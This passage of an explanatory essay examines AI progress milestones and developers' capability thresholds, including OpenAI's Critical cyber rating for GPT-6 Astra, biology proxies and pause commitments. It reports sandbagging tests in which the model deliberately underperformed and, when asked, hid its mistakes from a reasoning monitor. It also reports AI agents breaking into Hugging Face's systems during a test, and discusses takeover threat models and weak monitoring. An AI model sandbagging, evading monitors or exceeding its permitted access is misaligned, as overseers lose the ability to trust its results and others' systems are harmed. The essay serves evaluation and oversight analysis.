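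OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than its measures of activity, because the tasks that AI can't do become the bottleneck. Its evidence suggests that AI does a large and growing amount of the company's work, but people remain essential. Google found roughly the same at its own laboratory.

Reaching the 2028 goal, as OpenAI now describes it, would not fully automate AI research either, because the AI researcher would still need a human supervisor. Keeping that supervisor may be wise, since OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and many safety researchers fear that AI's abilities would grow faster than the methods for controlling it. But Forethought's model applies only once people are no longer needed, so a system could fully meet OpenAI's goal and still provide little evidence about whether r is above 1. A clearer goal for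 2028 would specify a success rate on tasks that outsiders choose and a limit on the minutes of human help per task.

### AI that could survive without people

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence proposed a much stricter milestone, a completely self-sufficient AI population. Such a population would include AI systems and their chips, robots, factories and power stations, and it could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

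Automated research at a software company is only a small part of what AI systems would have to do to sustain and copy themselves. They would also have to keep the electricity on and repair the buildings. At first they might make more copies of themselves by writing more efficient software, but eventually they would need more hardware. They would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print circuits on the wafers and build new data centres. As materials ran short they would have to invent substitutes, and they might have to protect themselves from geomagnetic storms and their own pollution.

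In one respect this is a closer counterpart to ignition than r = 1, because machines wear out. If chips and robots last five years on average, a fifth of them fail each year. The population then grows if it can build new ones equal to 25% of its stock each year, but shrinks until nothing is left if it can build only 15%. The threshold between growth and extinction is 20%, and wear corresponds to the heat that leaks from a plasma.

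The criterion depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. A very capable AI would fail it if people still maintained all the power stations by hand. Cotra counts this as an advantage. She expects companies to automate the AI industry within a couple of years of its becoming technically possible, and says that anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future. But the milestone is a poor measure of AI's abilities alone, because a ban on robots in power stations could delay it for decades without affecting what the models can do.

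She chose the milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. But she points out that AI might take control while still relying on people for physical work, so the lack of a self-sufficient AI population would not guarantee safety. She thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

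Cotra says the definition is more concrete than AGI, and it is, because it avoids arguments about which jobs count or which people to compare a system with. But it would still be very hard to verify. Tokamak operators can test for ignition by switching off the heaters, but nobody can remove humanity to run the corresponding test. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work and it is unclear whether the few remaining people could be replaced.

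Engineers could run a partial test by locking the doors of a mine, a chip factory and a power station and seeing how long the machines kept going. A warehouse full of spare parts could keep them running for a year without a breakdown, so the engineers would have to remove the stockpiles and wait for the original machines to wear out, which would take years. Even then, the system could still depend on people for something nobody had thought to list, such as an imported lubricant.

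## Capability thresholds and the commitments tied to them

Developers have to decide how closely to guard each new model long before AI could survive without people, and nobody can remove people to test whether it would. They base these decisions partly on capability thresholds, which they publish in safety frameworks. Each threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Unlike fusion researchers, who hope their next shot will pass a threshold, AI developers hope their next model won't, or at least that the safeguards will be ready when it does.

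### Three frameworks

The main documents are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Their thresholds for three kinds of ability compare as follows.

| Ability | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | High and Critical levels | none in its table of thresholds | one critical level |
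| Biological and chemical weapons | High: helps novices make known threats; Critical: helps experts make new ones, or does all the work itself | known weapons; new weapons | one critical level and a lower "tracked" level |
| AI research | High and Critical levels | could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or doubles the pace of progress | speeds up progress; replaces a team of researchers |

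A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can develop, without human help, "functional zero-day exploits" for flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit breaks into software through a flaw that its makers don't know about. A model also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

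Anthropic's higher biology threshold concerns AI that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" now needed to develop new weapons. To reach the threshold, a model would have to let a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities achieve what would require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists if the team had only the best AI of 2023. The weapon would have to be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

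A model reaches Google DeepMind's highest threshold for AI research when it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that tries to improve AI, at about the same cost.

| Question | OpenAI: cybersecurity | Anthropic: new weapons | Google DeepMind: AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What quantity? | ability to find and use unknown flaws | what a team gains over the AI of 2023 | share of a team's work that AI can do |
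| What system boundary? | model and tools, no human help | model and a well-funded team | model and tools, at comparable total cost |
| What threshold? | "many" hardened systems | doing without a rare specialist | "any team" |
| Who measures? | OpenAI, with some outside testers | Anthropic, with some outside reviewers | Google |
| Is one success enough? | for one system, but not for "many" | in principle, but nobody can safely run the trial | only if "any team" means one team |

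The phrase "any team" is also ambiguous. If Google had 100 such teams and a model could replace 40 of them, the model would have crossed the threshold if "any team" means at least one team, but not if it means every team. Anthropic is the most careful of the three about the comparison, but its threshold is the hardest to test directly because the test would involve making a weapon.

All three companies judge their own models. The critique *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes several of Google's latest changes but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

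The companies published thresholds before their models reached them, though they keep revising the wording. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and had revised it at least three times by July 2026. Under the July revision, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if progress holds steady only because AI makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

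Anthropic also stopped choosing its tests in advance, because tests chosen beforehand can miss new dangers or set off false alarms. Since 2024 it has required its staff to argue, from the best evidence available at the time, that a model is far enough below a threshold. The company has a fair point, since tests become outdated quickly, but the change gives it more freedom to choose evidence after seeing the results. Google DeepMind has similar freedom with its alert thresholds, which it sets below its critical levels as warnings. If a model reaches an alert threshold and the company decides that the real danger is still distant, it may move the threshold.

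### What sixty failures show

A model that breaks into a well-defended server once has the ability to do so, but a model that fails may have it too, because the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time. Fusion physicists rarely have to resolve this uncertainty, since nobody needs proof that a tokamak can't break even.

Suppose a model succeeds at some attack with probability p, and each attempt is independent of the others. It fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest success rate still plausible after n failures is the one that makes this probability 5%:

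$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The last column of the table shows the case where the model has this highest rate and an attacker can try 100 times.

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate | Attacker's chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 60 | 5% | 99% |
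| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

Sixty failures sound reassuring, but they are compatible with a model that would almost certainly succeed for a patient attacker.

The bound also applies only to the methods the testers tried. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its test results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better instructions, longer runs or different software might bring out more. In one test, GPT-6 Astra first broke into a web browser after 29 hours. If testers had stopped every attempt after a day, they could have recorded 60 failures in 60 attempts.

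A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of those by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't catch Astra reliably if the model tried this. OpenAI asked for the deception in these tests, so they don't show that Astra does it unprompted. But the 3/n bound assumes that the model isn't failing on purpose, and OpenAI can't fully check that assumption.

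How testers score refusals can also determine whether a model beats an expert baseline. On 60 questions about the practical side of making biological weapons, Astra answered 38 correctly, below the expert baseline of 48. OpenAI then counted Astra's 16 refusals and evasive answers as correct, which raised the total to 54. OpenAI used the higher figure, which is sensible because some users will find a way around refusals.

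### Which announcements cost money

A company that announces it has crossed a capability threshold takes on work and expense, while one that announces general AI can expect attention, customers and investment. After deciding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, tightened access to them and paused internal work that didn't meet its new rules. It now runs a monitor on every task in which Astra uses tools. OpenAI says this takes significant computing power and warns that false alarms will interrupt some legitimate work. According to Constantin, Sam Altman said the release had taken longer than hoped.

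Other things being equal, an admission that a model has crossed a threshold is therefore more believable than a denial, and a claim of AGI deserves more suspicion than either. There are exceptions, because a warning that a model can break into almost anything also advertises it to customers who want to find their own weaknesses first. OpenAI sells them access through a programme called Daybreak. Even so, the delay and the monitoring were real burdens, whereas Greg Brockman's statement that AGI had arrived with Astra placed none on the company.

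### Astra's "Critical" rating

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. The system card, published with the model two days later, also rates Astra High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement.

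The first evidence came from ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra got a perfect score at every level of effort tested, but OpenAI did not trust this result. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and broke in using a different published flaw from its training data. OpenAI then built a new set from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it also found two previously unknown flaws.

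The most convincing tests were against widely used software with its defences on. Astra received the source code, standard tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. Experts watched for safety but could not make suggestions. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the build turned out to lack some of the protections that ordinary users have. The experts asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, and it did so in another 12 hours. In a separate test on an operating system, it went from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours.

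These tests come close to a single-demonstration criterion, because an exploit either works or it doesn't, and the makers of the software can check it themselves. OpenAI is withholding the product names until the makers have had time to fix the flaws, so for now no one else can check its claims.

Irregular, an outside security laboratory, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and a widely used cloud database. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

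The seven failures don't cancel a verified success, because by the formula above they leave success rates of up to about 35% on such challenges plausible, and Irregular may have given Astra less time or fewer helpers. There is still some doubt about whether the results meet the wording of the threshold. Irregular's findings support "many", OpenAI's own tests support "hardened", and only two targets in the published evidence clearly support both. Despite this doubt, OpenAI took the more burdensome option and treated the threshold as met, as a company should when a threshold marks a danger.

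### Claude Mythos 5.2 and new biological weapons

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its strongest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold for new weapons. In September it had already treated a weaker model as reaching the lower threshold, for known weapons (*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

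His doubt is reasonable because everyone in this field has to rely on proxies. OpenAI has published the proxies it uses for its Critical level, which is similar to Anthropic's higher threshold. These proxies require a model to predict the results of unpublished or withheld laboratory experiments.

| What the model predicts | Astra's best result | OpenAI's provisional threshold |
|---|---|---|
| which altered shells of a harmless virus still assemble properly | 0.53 | 0.60 |
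| how single changes affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| which animals' cells three bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| which mutations will appear in a virus of bacteria (lower is better) | 12.6 | 9.4 |

Astra missed all four marks, so OpenAI did not rate it Critical. The marks depend partly on judgment. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set three of them, and says setting them was difficult. If the mark for the virus-shell test had been 0.50, Astra would have passed it. Passing all four tests would still not show that a model could design a weapon, since predicting an experiment is easier than inventing a pathogen. A model could also conceivably help a weapons team in a way that none of the tests measures.

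A score below a threshold is also weak evidence about the next model's abilities. On an internal test of breaking out of restricted software, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded against one of 22 targets and its successor, Astra, succeeded against ten, though Astra did no better than Sol on the virus shells. So Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2 may well be correct, as Mowshowitz thinks, but it gives little assurance about the next model.

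### A trial with 153 novices

For the lower biology thresholds, researchers can measure the danger more directly by giving beginners harmless laboratory work and seeing whether AI helps. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models or with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core set of tasks, and the difference was not significant.

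The trial is better evidence than an exam score because it includes pipettes, contamination and human error. OpenAI reports that Astra got 56% on virology troubleshooting questions on which human experts averaged 22%, but a score like that alone doesn't show that AI can turn any beginner into a competent technician. The trial tested older models, but it shows why OpenAI says that further laboratory studies might change its High rating.

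The models may still have helped. Only four or five people in each group finished, so chance could easily have hidden a real effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would have needed about 630 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. They would have had to train, supervise and provide laboratory space for four times as many people.

The results appeared about half a year after the work ended, and by then developers had released stronger models. Nobody could repeat the trial for every release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, so a summer-long trial begun at the first release would have ended after the model was replaced. A threshold based on human performance will therefore usually depend on an old trial and an argument about how much has changed since. Developers could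 shorten the gap by keeping a laboratory and a pool of volunteers ready, and testing one model a year to check their cheaper proxy tests.

### A "low" risk, and the reasons for it

METR's review of Anthropic concerned the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend. This risk depends on what a model would choose to do as well as what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models were unlikely to be good at acting in secret, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably contain much of the remaining danger. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report.

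In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

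How long the conclusion holds depends on why the risk is low. Anthropic's methods may work on the next model if the risk is low because the company knows how to train well-behaved models, but if the reason is that models can't yet do great harm unnoticed, the conclusion will stop holding as they improve. The report covered models as of 15 July. METR's review came out 97 days later, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 less than three weeks after that.

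Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could check its reasoning but not repeat its measurements. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, which covered AI's role in Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors speed up. METR added that much of this evidence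 could plausibly be read in several ways. The greater access gave the evaluators a better view but left the public with less to check, and even the evaluators who saw all the evidence couldn't say for certain whether the models had crossed the threshold.

### The promise in OpenAI's charter

A capability threshold matters only if someone has committed to act when it is reached. OpenAI's oldest commitment of this kind is its charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. The promise depends on how close that project is to AGI, not on a particular danger.

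By late 2026 the charter's example of a trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, no longer seemed remote. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gave a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028. But his forecast used his own definition and covered the whole field, while the charter requires one particular project to be ahead and to be judged safety-conscious. OpenAI would make these judgments itself, knowing that if it found the conditions met, it could lose much of its business. It would work out the details in a separate agreement with each project, and an agreement between two large competitors to stop competing might also draw antitrust scrutiny.

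If Brockman's claim about Astra is true and OpenAI has already built AGI, nobody else can come close to building it first, so the promise can never apply. There is no sign that he made the claim for this reason. But OpenAI decides whether it has built AGI, and would be released from its promise if it had, which is another good reason to let outsiders decide.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, was stricter. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, that version committed the company to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a new danger level before adequate safeguards were ready, regardless of what anyone else did.

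Anthropic withdrew it on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

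The argument depends on how much a careful company affects the risk from its competitors, which nobody has measured. Suppose the careful company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and two careless ones have 3% each, for a total of about 7%. If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 6%. If its research and example had been keeping the others' risk down, and each of them rises to 4% without it, the total rises to about 8%. But if competition from the careful company had been making the others hurry, their risk would fall when it stopped, and the total would drop below 6%.

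Anthropic retained some conditional promises. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as long as needed to make a strong case for safety. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until its own is as strong. Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation people worry about most. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

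Google DeepMind allows similar reasoning when it decides whether to release a model. If other public models have the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, it may take that into account, because its own release would then add little risk. That is often true of a single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

Critics used the February change against Anthropic when the company went public. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The organisers cited the dropped commitment. *AISN #86*, an issue of the centre's newsletter, reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week, from both safety researchers and people who want faster progress.

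Anthropic's argument works better against pausing than against promising to pause. A promise places little burden on a company until it nears a threshold, and before then competitors can copy the promise and legislators can use it as a model. GovAI notes that safety frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But a promise means little if the company has already concluded that keeping it would do harm, and it was better for Anthropic to say so openly than to wait until the promise required a pause.

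A safeguard can be difficult to keep in place even when the developer still stands by its commitment. Anthropic disclosed in August that its filters for dangerous biology requests had a gap that it had failed to notice for eleven months. The threshold had triggered the right safeguard on paper, so outsiders who checked only the announcement would have had no reason for concern.

### A delay that no threshold triggered

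On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, though smaller experiments would continue. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and no threshold in the policy required it. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse were better. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research more capable ones.

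The announcement is some evidence for Anthropic's position, since the company slowed down without a rule forcing it to. But the slowdown may have little effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days. This is probably partly because Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' work will continue during the delay.

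OpenAI had also halted some training for two weeks that summer, but because of an accident. During a cybersecurity test, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August, once it had met new security requirements.

The two companies chose different ways to end a pause. Anyone can check whether six weeks have passed, but that time can pass without any improvement in security or alignment. Meeting a list of requirements is a better reason to restart, provided that someone outside the company can see the list and confirm that the work is done.
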